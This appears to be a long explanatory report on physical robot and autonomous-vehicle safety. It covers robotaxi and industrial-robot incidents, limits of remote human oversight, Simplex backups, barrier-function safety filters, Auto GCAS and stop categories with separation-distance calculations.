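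Zero injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is encouraging if Tesla's benchmark is right, because human drivers who averaged 9.1 over that distance would have none only about once in 9,000 tries. It does not show that Tesla is safer than Waymo, because a fleet with Waymo's rate would average about two injury crashes over the same distance and have none about one time in eight. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had just over half a crash involving pedestrians or cyclists, so zero such crashes is almost no evidence about their safety.

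In September 2026, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later alleged that they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. It is unclear whether a safety monitor was in the car, which would determine whether this injury claim belongs in Tesla's total.

### The Santa Monica collision

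On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica and ran across the road between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026).

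Waymo says the car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. Slowing that much takes about 0.8 seconds at the braking rate used in the earlier examples, 6 m/s². To brake as early as the car did, a remote supervisor with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and Waymo's US network delay would have had to see the girl about 3.8 seconds before the impact. She was probably in view for much less time, because the distance from the queue to the car's right headlight was perhaps three metres, which a running child covers in about a second.

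Judging from the layout of the road, no remote person could have prevented the collision by reacting to her, but the NTSB has not published how long she was visible. Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not confirmed this estimate.

A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Over a fixed distance, constant braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The car's braking reduced it by at least 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped in time from any speed up to about 16 mph (√253 ≈ 15.9). The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Waymo's rounded speeds are too imprecise to prove that 15 mph would have been slow enough, but they suggest that choosing a lower speed before the girl appeared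 could have done more than any reaction afterwards.

NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Police noted that the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and its crossing guard. The remote agent, in Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA is also investigating this part of the response, since a car's actions after an impact can cause further injury, as they did when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

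### Industrial and warehouse robots

Deaths caused by industrial robots are rare. For a study published in 2023, Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, searched the national register of fatal work injuries. He found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths, and in 78% the robot struck the worker. Many of these strikes happened during maintenance.

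The true number may be higher, because Layne had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot", which would miss an entry that mentioned only a machine. The total also can't be converted into a risk per hour, since nobody records how long people spend within reach of a robot. A technician who enters a robot's cage for ten minutes a week may face most of the danger in those ten minutes. OSHA's technical manual warns that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, repair and adjustment, when a worker may be inside the area normally closed off by guards.

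In 2016, a robot crushed and killed Regina Elsea at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. She and three colleagues had entered an enclosed robot cell to deal with a sensor fault. Nobody had locked out the machine, which means cutting its power and securing the switch so that it cannot restart, and it started while they were inside. The company pleaded guilty in 2020 to wilfully breaking the lockout rule. Elsea had almost no time to escape once the robot moved, but a padlock on the power switch would have protected her without anyone having to react.

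Guards and lockouts can also fail to protect someone whose job is to test a robot while it is powered. In November 2023, a robot in a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, grabbed a technician who was inspecting its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor. According to South Korean press reports, it had failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers.

Newer US data cover injuries as well as deaths. Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen (2024) examined the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022, mainly amputations and hospital admissions. They found 77 robot accidents. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, typically resulting in amputated fingers or fractures to the head and body. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly resulting in broken legs and feet. The federal database leaves out states that run their own workplace safety programmes, and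 employers do not always report the injuries they should.

Warehouse robots can also injure people by changing the pace and type of their work. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal published internal Amazon records in which serious injuries were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots than at those without. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran later found that robotic Amazon warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Reveal's "serious" category included injuries that only restricted a worker's duties. Robots seem to spare workers some dangerous tasks while making them repeat others more often, and a remote stop button would not prevent strain injuries from repetitive work.

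### Humanoids, delivery robots, drones and surgery

Humanoid robots have almost no public safety record, and the most detailed claim about their safety comes from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that one robot malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance. Videos of humanoids falling or flailing are common online, but they rarely show whether software or a person was controlling the robot.

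Small delivery robots on pavements are light and slow, so they mostly cause obstruction and minor collisions. A stopped robot can still be dangerous, depending on where it is. In January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks, though nobody was hurt. The robot's operator, Coco Robotics, blamed a hardware failure. A remote agent could have seen the problem but could not have driven the disabled robot off the tracks.

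Delivery drone crashes are better investigated because the NTSB covers aviation. In December 2024, two Amazon drones fell from about 200 feet at a test site in Oregon. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reported in 2025, their laser sensors gave false readings in the rain, so the software registered the drones as landed and cut the power. An earlier model had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon had left them off the new one. Amazon disputed that the missing switches caused the crashes. A fall from 200 feet takes about 3.5 seconds, and a pilot could not have saved the drones with the propellers stopped.

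In October 2025 two more Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and the NTSB opened an investigation. A crane does not appear suddenly, so a person with a clear view might have had time to respond. But Amazon's drones fly without a pilot steering each one, and a supervisor may not have been watching that part of the route.

Surgical robots need separate treatment because a surgeon directly controls the instruments in nearly all current operations. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) counted 10,624 adverse events in reports to the US medical regulator from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The malfunctions included broken instrument parts falling into patients and electrical sparks. From 2007 to 2013, there were about 83 injuries or deaths per 100,000 operations. These figures are old, and a report does not prove that the robot caused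 the harm. The reports are evidence about hardware and surgery, but we can't tell from them how safe an autonomous surgical robot would be.

### What failed

The table sorts twelve cases by their main failure. Planning means the robot chose a bad action after perceiving the scene, and organisation covers staffing, procedures and management. The last column shows whether the oversight window was too short for an attentive person to prevent the harm.

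| Case | Main failure | Window too short? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo collision in Santa Monica, 2026 | Not established | Yes |
| Tesla robotaxi that hit a dog | Not established | Probably |
| Amazon test drones in Oregon, 2024 | Perception | Yes |
| Ajin factory death, 2016 | Organisation | Yes |
| Goseong packing plant death, 2023 | Perception | Probably |
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Perception and organisation | No |
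| Waymo cars passing school buses, 2025 | Planning | No |
| Wrong answer about an Austin school bus, 2026 | Remote help | No |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Organisation | No |
| Tesla crashes under remote driving, 2025–2026 | Remote help | No |
| Amazon drones and the Arizona crane, 2025 | Not established | Unknown |
| Coco robot on the Miami railway, 2026 | Hardware | Unknown |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the dog ran into the street and survived. Tesla's remote-driving crashes count as "No" because a person was already in control and steered the cars into obstacles at low speed.

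The outcome probably depended on a short window for human oversight in five of the twelve cases, and did not in five others. These are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, so the even split doesn't show how common each type is. Dramatic collisions attract investigators, so they are more likely to be documented than incidents in which a robot stops in time.

Faster human reactions would have changed few of these outcomes. In the five cases where time was short, a person would have needed to react within a second or two, or could not have regained control at all. In most of the other five, the person had enough time but was distracted, gave a wrong answer or was busy with other cars. The Ajin death in a sense belongs to both groups, because the workers had very little time to react once the robot moved but as long as they needed to lock it out beforehand.

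### What the records leave out

The federal crash data are poorly suited to studying remote help. Companies record whether a car had a driver, no driver or a remote person, but Teoh and colleagues point out that the remote category does not distinguish remote driving from remote advice. Both Cruise and Waymo had remote staff, but in the sample Cruise used the remote category, while Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator. A researcher who sorted by this field would wrongly conclude that remote help played no part in any of Waymo's crashes.

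The records also do not show how often remote agents help cars in commercial service, and all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey. According to the California DMV, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state between December 2024 and November 2025, and they must report when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. Those reports do not measure remote help in commercial service. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five crashes under remote driving, but they cannot be converted into a crash rate without knowing how often remote driving occurs.

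When companies redact crash descriptions, outsiders can't see what caused the crashes. For months Tesla withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as "confidential business information", as Fortune reported in February 2026. Outsiders learned that remote operators had been driving in some of the crashes only when the descriptions became public in May. Tesla still withholds descriptions of crashes involving its test drivers, according to AutoGuide. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Those fatal crashes do not belong in a driverless crash rate because a human has to supervise the cars, but the missing descriptions would help show whether drivers had time to step in.

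Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable, so a company's reports could fall after that date even if its cars drove as before. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow, and IIHS considers the present reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

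The largest gap in the data on oversight windows is the lack of near-miss records. If a warehouse robot stops 5 cm from someone's foot, or a remote agent catches a mistake with half a second left, there is usually no injury and nothing to report. Near misses happen more often than crashes, and records of them would show how much time people had to respond. Companies could record when a hazard became visible, when a person or safety system responded, and the last moment at which a response would have worked. Cars already log most of this, but factories would need to add sensors, and workers would need to trust that they would not lose their jobs for reporting a close call.

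## Backup controllers and safety filters that act without a person

The automatic car in the cyclist example stopped in time because it began to brake after 0.2 seconds. But a fast reaction protects people only if the software is reliable, and nobody can fully verify a learned controller. Engineers can leave the learned controller in charge and add a second one that is simple enough to verify.

### The Simplex design

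Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this approach in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's Simplex design, the classic form of runtime assurance, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) illustrates the use of a backup with a program that sorts a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, so a slow one that is simple enough to prove correct serves as its backup. The fast program runs first, but it can only rearrange items, not add, delete or change them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result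 is correct whatever the fast program does.

A robot's command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only the state it would lead to. In each control cycle:

1. The unverified main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the robot's state after that command.
3. If the verified backup could still keep the robot safe from that state, the robot carries out the command.
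4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the command and the backup takes over immediately.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws Boeing developed for the 747. The aircraft should stay within conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable while the normal controller is in use. Sha considers the older control laws a good backup because engineers had used them for over 25 years and understood them well.

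In such a design, engineers have to verify that faults in the main controller cannot corrupt the backup or the monitor, that the backup runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed can happen. Sha's group worked on building the backup into a separate chip so that an operating system crash would not affect it.

### Why one control cycle matters

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs *v*²/2*a* = 1 metre to stop. The monitor runs every tenth of a second, and at one check the robot is 1.15 metres from the wall.

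If the monitor checks only the robot's present position, it calculates 15 cm to spare and lets the robot continue. By the next check the robot has travelled another 20 cm and is 95 cm from the wall, too close to stop in time. It hits the wall at about 0.45 metres per second, even though the backup brakes as hard as it can.

A correct monitor uses the distance at the next check. For a robot at distance *d*, with Δ*t* seconds between checks, the backup must take over if

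*d* − *v* × Δ*t* < *v*²/2*a*

At 1.15 metres from the wall, waiting one more cycle would leave the robot 0.95 metres in which to stop. It needs 1 metre, so it brakes immediately and stops 15 cm from the wall. The monitor's calculation must also include any acceleration the main controller has requested and any delay in the sensors or brakes. The proof that the backup is safe covers only states from which it can still recover, and switching one cycle late can start the backup outside those states.

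### Safety filters and barrier functions

With Simplex, the robot follows either the main controller or the backup, so near an obstacle it may alternate between driving normally and braking hard. A safety filter instead changes the requested command only as much as it has to. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which measures how much safety margin the robot has in state *x*. The safe set contains every state where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

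d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and the right side limits how quickly it may shrink. This limit becomes stricter as the margin gets smaller. If the condition always holds, the margin after *t* seconds is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−*αt*), so a margin that starts positive never reaches zero.

If a requested command meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, it finds the closest permitted command *u* by minimising ‖*u* − *u*requested‖² subject to the condition. For many robots, this optimisation problem is small enough for an ordinary processor to solve in a few milliseconds or less.

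For a robot approaching a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus a minimum gap. At speed *v*, *h* shrinks by *v* metres per second, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *α* × *h*. With *α* = 2 per second and *h* = 0.4 metres, the robot may travel at up to 0.8 metres per second. The filter reduces a request for 1.5 metres per second to 0.8 and leaves a request for 0.5 unchanged.

This assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. With 2 metres to spare, the same rule allows 4 metres per second, but the warehouse robot needs 4 metres to stop from that speed. The safe set therefore has to include the stopping distance, where *d* is now the spare distance:

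*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) ≥ 0

The robot's command is now an acceleration *u*, and d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*. Putting this into the barrier condition gives

*u* ≤ *a* × (*αh*/*v* − 1)

The table shows what the filter allows the robot to do at 2 metres per second, with *α* = 2 per second and *a* = 2 m/s².

| Spare distance | Margin *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s² |
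| 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −1.0 m/s² |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | −1.6 m/s² |
| 1.0 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² (full braking) |

At the edge of the safe set, the filter requires full braking, which the robot can deliver. A badly chosen barrier function may require harder braking than the robot can deliver, and then the filter permits none of the commands the robot can carry out.

The value of *α* sets how early the filter intervenes. With *α* = 2, the robot must start slowing down at 2 metres, but with *α* = 10 it can keep its speed until 1.2 metres. A high *α* makes the robot more productive but leaves less room for errors and delays. The control cycle must also be short enough for the chosen *α*, or the robot can use up its margin between two checks.

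### Computing the safe set

The safe set for the wall has a simple formula, but most robots have several moving parts and face moving obstacles. Reachability analysis computes the safe set for them. In its most direct form, a computer divides all possible states into a grid and marks the collision states as unsafe. It then also marks any state from which every available command could lead to an unsafe state in the next time step, given the worst disturbance the designers allow for. It repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set.

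The computation required rises steeply with the number of dimensions, meaning the number of values needed to describe a state. The wall problem has two, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 values for each has 10,000 points. A simple model of a car has four (two for position, plus heading and speed), which gives 100 million points. An arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points, more than any computer could store.

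Researchers reduce the computation by splitting the problem into smaller ones or by using a simpler model with a larger safety margin. They can also train a neural network to approximate the safe set, but then somebody has to verify the network. Simulating one backup manoeuvre from the robot's present state and checking that it works takes much less computation. This check rejects some states from which a different manoeuvre would have succeeded, but if the prediction is correct, it never accepts a state from which the backup would fail. The US Air Force uses this approach to keep fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

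### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, flies the aircraft away from the ground and hands control back. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and it had saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

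*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes a system that automatically steers an aircraft away from terrain. The computer scans a stored terrain map around the aircraft's projected path and keeps the highest point in each distance band. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The aircraft would continue for a short delay, roll its wings level, pull up at 5 g and climb away. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, external load and available thrust. The system begins the recovery at the last moment when the predicted path still clears the terrain, with an allowance for errors.

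F-16s climb well enough to need only this one manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, explains that slower planes climb less well but can turn more tightly. The project's software therefore also evaluates climbing turns to the left and right.

Taiwan's F-16s do not have the system yet. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that one of their pilots lost consciousness in December 2025, and the aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke the pilot. Remote supervision rarely succeeds when the person at the controls is unconscious, and it worked here because the aircraft had started so high.

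Another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former instructor told NOWnews that people should not simply blame the aircraft's lack of a backup system, because that system depends on data from the mission computer and could not have acted if the computer had failed. His point applies to any backup that shares a component with the system it protects.

### Why it waits until nearly the last moment

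*Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) found that earlier warning systems went off so often that pilots learned to ignore them. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots who find the system intrusive can switch it off, and it then can't prevent a collision.

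To find out when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of what felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) define the nuisance budget as the interval between the point when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature and the point when even the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

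The designers measured this interval in time because distance alone doesn't show how soon an aircraft will hit the ground. An aircraft 300 metres up will hit the ground in 30 seconds if it descends at 10 metres per second, but in 1.2 seconds if it dives at 250 metres per second.

Waiting this long also gives the system information about the pilot, because a conscious pilot who knew which way was up would already have reacted (Aviation Today, 2018). Since the system takes over only when the pilot's time to act has almost run out, an alert pilot loses very little control.

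Uber's system paused for a fixed one second before braking hard, even when the car didn't have a second to spare, whereas Auto GCAS waits only as long as its recovery maneuver would still work.

Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, try to get the same late response from a barrier function. They call a recovery nuisance-free if the aircraft comes close to a safety buffer above the terrain without entering it, and at least one control reaches its limit before the closest approach. An ordinary barrier filter with a low *α* would fail this test because it starts correcting gently long before it needs to. Their design adapts the barrier function to the flight conditions so that it acts later and more forcefully.

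Acting so late leaves almost no time to correct a mistake. The test team originally allowed pilots to override the recovery at any time, but the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude from a 0.3-second override, according to Skoog, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR. The operational version still has an override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Pilots can use it to stop a mistaken recovery, but if disoriented they could also override a correct one.

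According to Skoog, flight testers first required the automatic recovery to start at least four seconds before the last moment at which it would still work. They gradually reduced this margin to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew felt uncomfortable. By 2009, a research F-16 had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries during 22 years of development.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because of its lack of false alarms. The pilots' trust also grew because the recovery resembled what they would have done themselves, and because two arrows on the display moved together as an automatic recovery approached. The researchers warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively, for example by using the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go.

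### How well it works

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, but the page is undated and may be older. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness and the aircraft dived. The system rolled it upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to help.

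Such cases are strong evidence that the system can save a pilot who has no other protection. They don't establish its success rate, which would also require counting its failures. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of deaths from such crashes, but Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design goal based on past accidents. FAA VAIL Project claims that no F-16 has crashed this way since the Air Force installed the system. However, a U.S. Air Force investigation found that an F-16 hit the ground in April 2018 after its pilot lost consciousness. The claim is hard to reconcile with that crash unless the aircraft lacked the system or had it switched off.

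The Air Force has since extended the system to the F-35, and the US Navy plans to install it on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. *Small UAV Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design Considerations* (Sorokowski, Skoog and colleagues, 2015) reports that a version for small drones has also flown.

Moving a ground collision avoidance system to a different kind of aircraft can bring back false alarms. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a version for light aircraft. This version prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions, but it would have intervened unnecessarily in more than 30% of over 8,000 recorded real flights, especially near airports. The F-16 fleet has had about 12 saves since 2014, so a pilot can expect a useful intervention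 extremely rarely and would probably switch off a system that interfered on about a third of flights.

Landing makes this harder, because the pilot approaches the ground on purpose. Robot arms have the same problem, since they have to touch a cup to pick it up. Their filters therefore need to distinguish contacts that are part of the task from other contacts.

### Filters around learned controllers

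Designing a filter requires knowing how the robot moves, but not how the main controller chooses its commands, so a filter can work with a VLA model that nobody fully understands. Li and colleagues report that models that generate their commands piece by piece can be too slow for precise, rapid control, and a filter also helps with this weakness. If a model instead outputs a second of movement at once and the robot moves at 0.8 metres per second, the robot travels 80 cm before the model uses a new image. A filter that runs 100 times a second can recheck the commands every 8 mm if its sensors are fast enough.

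*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to existing VLA models. In tests with obstacles near the objects the robot had to handle, the paper reports that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by 59% and task success by 17%. A filter can improve both because a robot that knocks something over often fails its task as well. The gains are large, but they come from a benchmark that the same team designed, and they don't guarantee that a robot will avoid obstacles in an unfamiliar kitchen.

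*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a learned walking controller. A humanoid doesn't follow commands exactly, because it sways and its feet slip. The researchers used recordings of the real robot to learn how its movements differed from a simple model, and included that uncertainty in the filter. The robot avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors. The filter's safety guarantee is probabilistic, so it limits the probability of a violation but does not rule one out.

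A safety supervisor's delay can matter as much as its accuracy. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a proposed supervisor for Amazon's warehouse robots. When a robot detects a person within its braking distance, it would have to issue a stop command within 100 milliseconds in 95% of cases and within 150 milliseconds in all cases. At 2 metres per second, a robot travels 30 cm in 150 milliseconds. In one hazard scenario, 50 robots operate in an area designed for 20, which raises the delay from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any component failing. These are requirements and scenarios, not test results, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the first trial with ten robots.

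A filter also can't ensure that the robot finishes its task. If a person stands between the robot and a shelf, and the main controller keeps commanding the robot to drive straight ahead, the closest safe command may be to stand still indefinitely. The robot then needs a new plan, and a way to stop safely if it doesn't find one.

### What the guarantee depends on

The strongest objection to safety filters is that they rely on the robot's own estimate of where everything is, and their mathematical proofs hold only if that estimate is accurate. If the cameras miss a person, the filter treats that part of the floor as empty and lets the robot drive there.

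Designers can handle small measurement errors by adding a margin. The software in FAA VAIL Project, for example, scans the ground around the predicted path as well as the path itself, because the aircraft's position is uncertain. A margin doesn't help if the robot fails to detect someone at all. Negri's scenarios include workers in yellow vests whom the software misclassifies with high confidence because its training data had no such clothing. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any solid object avoids the need to classify people, although it can miss things outside its field of view.

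Designers can also treat space that the robot can't see as occupied. In another of Negri's scenarios, a passing robot blocks the laser for 67 milliseconds while someone walks into the hidden space. A robot moving at 2 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second get 24 cm closer in that time, so an extra 24 cm of clearance would be enough. Longer blockages require a lower speed. Statistical alarms may help detect when perception has become unreliable.

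If Auto GCAS can't verify the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off. This makes sense with a pilot on board, because a recovery in the wrong direction could cause a crash. A robot with no person in control would be left with only its unverified controller, so it usually needs to slow down or stop when its filter stops working.

The model of the robot's motion can also be wrong. If water on the floor halves the warehouse robot's braking to 1 m/s², it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second instead of 1. Engineers can assume the weaker braking, but then the robot can go no faster than 1.4 metres per second when it is 1 metre from a wall, even when the floor is dry. If the robot measures its grip as it drives, it can go faster on a dry floor, but the estimate has to be correct before it needs to brake.

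The third condition is that disturbances stay within the limits that the designers assumed. Negri proposes limiting robots to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and half that within 1 metre. If a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes 150 milliseconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it travels 0.4 metres before it stops. Someone who starts 2 metres away and walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.04 metres in that time, so they remain more than half a metre apart. But someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.95 metres in the same time, so they would reach the robot while it is still moving.

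To stop before the runner reaches it, the robot could travel at no more than about 0.8 metres per second when the runner is 2 metres away. Designing for faster people makes the robot slower around everyone. The robot still can't prevent someone from running into it once it has stopped, though that collision would usually be much less dangerous.

### Harms without a simple geometric form

Barrier functions can also apply to quantities other than distance. Sha's article describes a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine. The patient is an unverified controller, and the pump has to stay safe even if they press the button too often. A designer could define *h* as the maximum safe amount of the drug minus the amount in the patient's body, and block any dose that would make *h* negative.

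The same pump would deliver the wrong drug with the same precautions if a nurse loaded it by mistake. The drug is either right or wrong, so no quantity gradually approaches a limit. A robot that delivers medicine can likewise move safely and still give a patient someone else's pills. These errors need a different kind of check. The robot could scan the label and release the package only if it matches the prescription, much as the sorting program accepts a list only if it is in order. This works for errors that someone has anticipated and that the robot can check against a reliable record.

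A hot pan falls in between. A filter can keep it level and at least a metre from people, but only if the robot can detect that it is hot, for example with a thermal camera. Designers can therefore define much of this danger numerically. This is much harder for an instruction such as "clear the table", because the danger might be a knife left near a toddler or a cleaning product poured into a drinking glass. Rules written in ordinary language can cover more of these cases, but applying them usually requires another learned model, which is as hard to verify as the controller it checks.

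## Stopping safely when no one answers

Most of the safeguards described so far end with the robot stopping, but stopping can also cause harm, depending on how and where the robot stops and what it does next.

### Kinds of stop

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, and the machine stays off until someone deliberately resets it. A laser scanner or similar device triggers a protective stop automatically when somebody comes too close, and the robot may continue by itself once the area is clear.

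IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, describes three ways to stop one. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine under control and lose power only once it has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

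Cutting the power immediately, a category 0 stop, is often not the safest option. An arm without power depends on its mechanical brakes, so it can leave its planned path or sag before the brakes engage, and some grippers drop what they are holding. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but only if the motors and their controller still work. Category 0 is the better choice when engineers can't rely on the controller at all.

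Leaving a robot's power on makes it easier for people to work with it. The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists four methods for people and robots to work together: a monitored stop, guiding the robot by hand, monitoring speed and separation, and limiting power and force. In a monitored stop, the arm stands still under power while a worker is beside it, and a safety circuit cuts the power if the arm moves.

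### How much distance a stop needs

Speed and separation monitoring means that the robot keeps measuring how far away the nearest person is and begins a protective stop before the distance gets too small. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives the formula for the minimum distance, which Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain in detail. If the person and the robot each move at a steady speed until the robot brakes, it simplifies to

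*S* = *v*H × (*T*R + *T*S) + *v*R × *T*R + *B* + *C* + *Z*

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed *v*H, while the robot reacts (*T*R) and then stops (*T*S). The second term is how far the robot travels at speed *v*R before it starts to brake, and *B* is its braking distance. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

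Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that the specification assumes when the person's speed isn't measured. The robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. With a total of 0.2 metres for the margins *C* and *Z*, the minimum distance is about 1.1 metres. The table compares this with a slower robot that brakes equally hard, and with a robot that stops only when a supervisor presses a button. The supervisor's response takes 1.42 seconds, the allowance for slow responses from the robot-arm experiments.

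| Case | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot brakes | Margins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop, robot at 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Automatic stop, robot at 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| Stop button, robot at 1 m/s | 2.75 m | 1.42 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 4.52 m |

A stop button therefore can't protect someone who is 2 metres from the robot when the danger becomes visible, however good the brakes are. It can still keep the robot from moving again afterwards.

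In all three cases the person covers more ground than the robot. This is why slowing down helps so much. Halving the robot's speed also halves its braking time, so the person has less time to walk into its path. The formula doesn't suit tasks in which the robot has to touch someone, such as handing over a tool. For those, designers limit the robot's force instead.

ISO (2025) has since published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot cells. According to Humanoid Liability, a website about humanoid robot accidents and regulation, this edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066. Designers should take the exact terms and values from the new edition, but the physical reasoning behind the calculation is the same.

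### The minimal risk condition and UN Regulation 157

A car on a motorway needs a place to stop as well as enough distance. If it can't continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which includes where it stops, such as on a hard shoulder or in a parking space. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the term suggests more safety than it guarantees. In SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, it means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may still be high.

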